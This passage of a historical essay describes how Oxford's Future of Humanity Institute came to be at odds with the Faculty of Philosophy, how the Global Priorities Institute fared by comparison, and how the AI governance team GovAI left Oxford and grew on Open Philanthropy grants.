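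Open Philanthropy's money was meant to solve FHI's shortage of funds, but it probably made this mismatch worse. The 2018 award released most of its funds only as FHI hired, which gave the institute a strong reason to hire as fast as it could. Each hire needed a contract and administrative support from a Faculty that was already struggling to process FHI's hires. This explanation fits the order of events well, with growth from 2018, complaints about new restrictions in 2019 and 2020, and then the freeze. It does not rule out bad feeling on both sides.

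Some people sympathised with the Faculty for reasons other than administration. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that FHI had blurred the line between research and activism, citing its paper proposing a national institute for biological security. Another replied that social scientists often make policy recommendations, many of them more controversial. The second commenter is surely right about that paper, although members of the Faculty may have objected to some of FHI's stranger subjects.

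The scandals cannot have caused the freeze, which began about two years before Bankman-Fried's collapse and more than two years before Bostrom published his old email. In the same forum discussion, someone the university had consulted in a review of FHI's position wrote that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the email affair. Bostrom asked the university whether the email had influenced the closure, and he says it told him no. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it would have had reasons to avoid saying yes, especially after clearing him. The affair may still have mattered in 2023, when FHI badly needed allies elsewhere in Oxford and Bostrom could not speak to his own staff.

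### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which was in the same Faculty as FHI and had the same major funder, went on recruiting after FHI had lost the freedom to do so. Founded in 2018, GPI was close to effective altruism and studied how to do the most good, including by protecting the long-term future. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* (2021) records a grant of £2,391,333 over four years, sent through the university. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant in June 2021, when FHI had been under the freeze for more than six months.

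Having ties to effective altruism or taking Open Philanthropy's money therefore did not by itself stop the Faculty from working with an institute. The most likely reason it treated GPI differently is that GPI was much more like an ordinary academic department. GPI worked in philosophy, economics and psychology, and its *History of GPI* lists papers in journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Econometrica*, as well as 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures. An Oxford philosopher could judge most of its philosophical work by the usual standards. Ough calls it "less zany than FHI". The contrast supports the explanation that FHI and the Faculty were badly matched, and perhaps also the explanation that FHI's conduct was at fault. It does not rule out hostility towards FHI or Bostrom in particular.

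Ough's book, published in 2025, still counts GPI as a survivor of the Faculty's bureaucracy. GPI closed at the end of July that year, after seven years, without giving a public reason. Open Philanthropy's four-year grant would have run out at about the same time, but the funder had since made further grants for GPI's running costs, including two totalling £2,395,000, so that grant's end does little to explain the closure. GPI lasted through the years when FHI was shrinking, probably helped by its more conventional scholarship. Without a known reason for the closure, it is unclear whether the Faculty would have continued to house GPI.

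## GovAI inside and outside Oxford, 2016–2026

FHI's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 and was still growing in 2026. AI governance is the study of the policies, institutions and norms that shape how people develop and use AI. The team began at Yale University in 2016 as the Global Politics of AI Research Group, under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. At FHI it became the Governance of AI Program in 2017 and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018. GovAI gave 2018 as its founding date when it announced that it was leaving Oxford, but on its website it now dates its founding from its start at Yale.

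### From Yale to Oxford

Open Philanthropy began paying for Dafoe's research while he was still an assistant professor at Yale. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* (2017) records two gifts in July 2017, totalling $299,320. They covered two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, as well as salary, relocation and health insurance costs for the part of the year that Dafoe would spend at FHI in Oxford.

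In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave Oxford £323,646 ($429,770) for Dafoe to continue this research at FHI. Open Philanthropy named Nick Beckstead as the investigator, as it had for its two largest grants to the institute. Its much larger grant that year also included money for AI governance staff.

In May 2020 Open Philanthropy made its next grant to GovAI, $450,000, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that helps university researchers, rather than through Oxford. Open Philanthropy called the grant general support, though GovAI planned to use it for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount. The freeze had not yet begun, but an outside charity could probably pay for visitors more easily than the university could.

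Much of the team's research in these years was in history and political science. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and looked for lessons from 1944 to 1951 about governing other powerful technologies. According to GovAI's summary, they found that such radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical".

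Governments tend to call many things strategic. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), by Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe, offers a way to tell which assets, from oil to AI, need attention from the highest levels of the state.

Dafoe also worked with computer scientists. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) and a later comment in *Nature* argued that AI could help humanity cooperate, but only if scientists came to treat AI as "deeply social". The work led to a $15 million foundation for research on cooperative AI. DeepMind published an accompanying report, so Dafoe was already collaborating with the company that would soon employ him.

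### Two accounts of the departure

In 2021 GovAI said it was leaving Oxford because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind. The university had told the team that he could not hold appointments at both places, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his keeping the Oxford one. GovAI therefore decided to become an independent nonprofit. It said it had considered this before, mainly because the administrative overhead would be much lower and it could expand its activities. Most of its members already worked at other universities, or at companies and think tanks.

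Sandberg gives a blunter reason in FHI's final report, which is that the team left to escape the Faculty's restrictions.

Both accounts treat Oxford's administration as a reason for GovAI to leave, and they differ mainly over how much it mattered. Neither source is neutral. GovAI published its announcement while Ord, Garfinkel and three others from FHI were waiting for the university's approval to take part in the new organisation, so it had reason not to criticise the university. Sandberg wrote in 2024, just after the Faculty closed his institute.

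The timing fits GovAI's account, because the team stayed on under the freeze until Dafoe had another job. But GovAI's later writing fits Sandberg's account. In a review of 2021, Ben Garfinkel, by then acting director, called greater flexibility a particularly significant result of leaving. The first two examples GovAI listed were hiring and fundraising, both of which the Faculty had frozen.

Dafoe's new job also does not fully explain why the whole centre had to leave, since Garfinkel, who led GovAI outside Oxford, might have led it inside. Perhaps the university would accept only a more senior academic as head of a research centre. Perhaps FHI could not appoint one during the freeze, or the team no longer wanted to stay. The correspondence about the dual appointment would probably settle this, especially if it showed who refused and whether anybody proposed another director. It would also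 help to know whether the team had decided to leave before DeepMind approached Dafoe. This is partly guesswork, but the job probably determined when GovAI left, and the freeze gave it little reason to fight to stay.

The separation was gradual. When GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, it was in the same building as FHI. Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team.

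### A president at DeepMind

GovAI was not yet a separate legal entity. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, was its fiscal sponsor and handled much of its administration. Garfinkel ran the organisation, while Dafoe became its president and headed a team at DeepMind working on long-term AI strategy and governance.

This arrangement worried ofer, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and AI regulation could affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda included the legal tools that governments might use to control AI companies. In a comment on the announcement, ofer argued that a leader employed by DeepMind would have a severe conflict of interest over anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulation. At first ofer also claimed that Alphabet had a legal duty to maximise its share price, but later withdrew that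 claim and kept the objection, which does not depend on it.

GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. It said that most of its policy work had been cautious and had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. It was aiming for a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. People with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions, such as those about a ranking of AI companies by how responsibly they behaved.

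Recusal would work well enough for that ranking, since Dafoe could leave it to his colleagues. It would help much less if nobody proposed a ranking in the first place because the president's employer might dislike it. This was the harder part of ofer's objection, and GovAI's reply did not really address it. A habit of not taking sides on regulation is not very reassuring either, because a company that wanted to avoid regulation might be happy with it.

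But Dafoe ended up with a smaller role at GovAI than the one ofer had objected to. The original plan was for him to be co-leader, but he instead became president, advising the organisation and collaborating on research while Garfinkel was in charge. GovAI's researchers also became bolder about regulation while Dafoe was president. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that industry self-regulation was only a first step and that governments would have to intervene. They considered requiring licences for the most capable models. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, though not decisively, since large companies can afford licences more easily than their smaller rivals can.

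GovAI also said in 2021 that it did not accept money from private companies. ofer wanted it to rule out such donations in the future too, because the mere possibility of one can influence an organisation. GovAI's policy was to refuse any other gift that it believed might compromise its independence or accuracy. ofer pointed out that this left the judgement to people who might badly want the money.

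### The grants after Oxford

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy awarded it $2,537,600 that December to spend over two years on research and on training people for the field. If GovAI counted the whole grant in its 2021 total, about two-thirds of the money came from Open Philanthropy.

The table below gives Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to GovAI, with dates and amounts from Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' web pages.

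| Awarded | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Research and field-building | $2,537,600 |
| 2022 | Workshop on governing computing power | $50,532 |
| 2022 or 2023 | Research assistant | $19,200 |
| May 2023 | General support | $3,000,000 |
| October 2024 | General support | $2,500,000 |
| November 2024 | General support (two grants) | $1,000,000 |
| February 2025 | General support (two grants) | $2,995,207 |
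| February 2025 | Field-building | $441,613 |
| June 2025 | General support | $2,800,000 |

These grants total $15.3 million. The true figure is higher, because Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) mentions another award in May 2025 without giving its amount. Excluding that award, the 2025 grants total $6.2 million.

The May 2023 figure has been revised. In March 2024 Open Philanthropy listed the amount as $1,500,000, which was already an update. By July, according to Good Ventures, it had doubled to $3,000,000. Open Philanthropy therefore added at least $1.5 million to the grant more than ten months after awarding it.

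Most of the money was for general support, and GovAI could hire with it without first getting a university to approve each post.

Open Philanthropy again published very little about its reasons. Its grant descriptions are a few sentences long and mostly repeat that GovAI does research and trains people for the field.

### Depending on one funder

GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) names Open Philanthropy as the organisation's largest funder to date. GovAI was also about to secure a new commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its expenses for two years. Later figures are roughly in line with this. Between spring 2024 and June 2025, Open Philanthropy added at least $11.2 million, a little over 60% of the roughly $18 million that GovAI spent in 2024 and 2025. This share is inexact because some of the money was for later years.

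Other donors gave much less, where the amounts are public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, awarded GovAI $756,000 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. Open Philanthropy's known grants that year totaled more than eight times as much.

GovAI and Open Philanthropy were also connected through Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy employee who sat on GovAI's first advisory board with Dafoe, Toby Ord, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A funder with an employee on the board can learn a lot about how its money is being used. But it then has to judge an organisation that its own employee has advised, and researchers may be slower to criticise a funder represented on their board.

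GovAI acknowledged the financial risk in 2024, writing that a wider range of supporters would make it more resilient and that it expected to hire a full-time fundraiser that year. It was still planning to hire one when it published its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). By then its donors included Longview Philanthropy and The Waking Up Foundation as well as Open Philanthropy.

Both conflicts on the board ended in 2024, when GovAI became legally independent. It left its fiscal sponsor, by then called Effective Ventures, and set up an American charity with a British subsidiary. The advisory board became a formal board of directors, and Dafoe and Cotra stepped down. GovAI thanked them for their service and did not say that conflicts of interest were the reason. It considered dozens of candidates before inviting Jeffrey Ding and the former FHI administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh to join the board.

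### GovAI today

GovAI grew quickly after ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject for governments. By the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff, about as many as all of FHI had at its peak.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | about 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Spending | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Fellows on three-month placements | 24 | 36 | 81 |

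These figures come from GovAI's annual reports. Garfinkel's introduction to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 74 fellows for 2025 instead of 81, but only 81 matches the 125% increase that GovAI calculates. Spending rose that year partly because of the one-off cost of fitting out a London office. GovAI moved there from Oxford in April 2025 to be closer to policymakers and other organisations, and has since opened an office in Washington.

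The fellowships are GovAI's main way of bringing people into the field. Fellows do a supervised research project and attend seminars. Applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. GovAI reports that about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. As with FHI's research scholars, it is difficult to know how many would have found such jobs anyway. GovAI also hosts its own research scholars for a year at a time, and had 15 in 2025.

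Its research is now much closer to day-to-day policy than the work on the Baruch Plan was. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), for example, Luca Righetti tried to estimate harm from the results of tests on AI models. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but governments cannot tell from a test score how worried to be.

Righetti built a simple model from historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. He supposed that AI raised the share of people with a science or engineering degree who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimated that this would add 12,000 deaths a year on average, with none in most years and very many in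 a few. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reached similar central estimates, but all were very uncertain.

Other researchers at GovAI have compared the cost of building data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and studied how AI might affect jobs. Anderljung helped lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI has lent staff to the British government and advises AI companies on their safety policies. Some of its people have gone to work for those companies. Of the three core staff whose departures it announced in 2024, two went to Anthropic. So there was still a question of how independent GovAI could be from the industry after Dafoe left the board.

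### New money for Oxford

Open Philanthropy continued to fund work at Oxford after GovAI left and FHI closed. It gave the university's Blavatnik School of Government $264,666 for a two-year project on protecting advanced AI systems from cyber theft (*University of Oxford AI Cybersecurity Project*).

A much larger grant came less than a year after FHI closed. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) dates it to March 2025 and gives the amount as £4,251,555, or about $5.4 million, over four years. The grant is for a new programme in technical AI governance, or technical analysis that can help people govern AI effectively, and will support postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Toby Ord now works at the initiative, which is outside the Faculty of Philosophy. It is part of the Oxford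 Martin School, which paid for FHI's first researchers.
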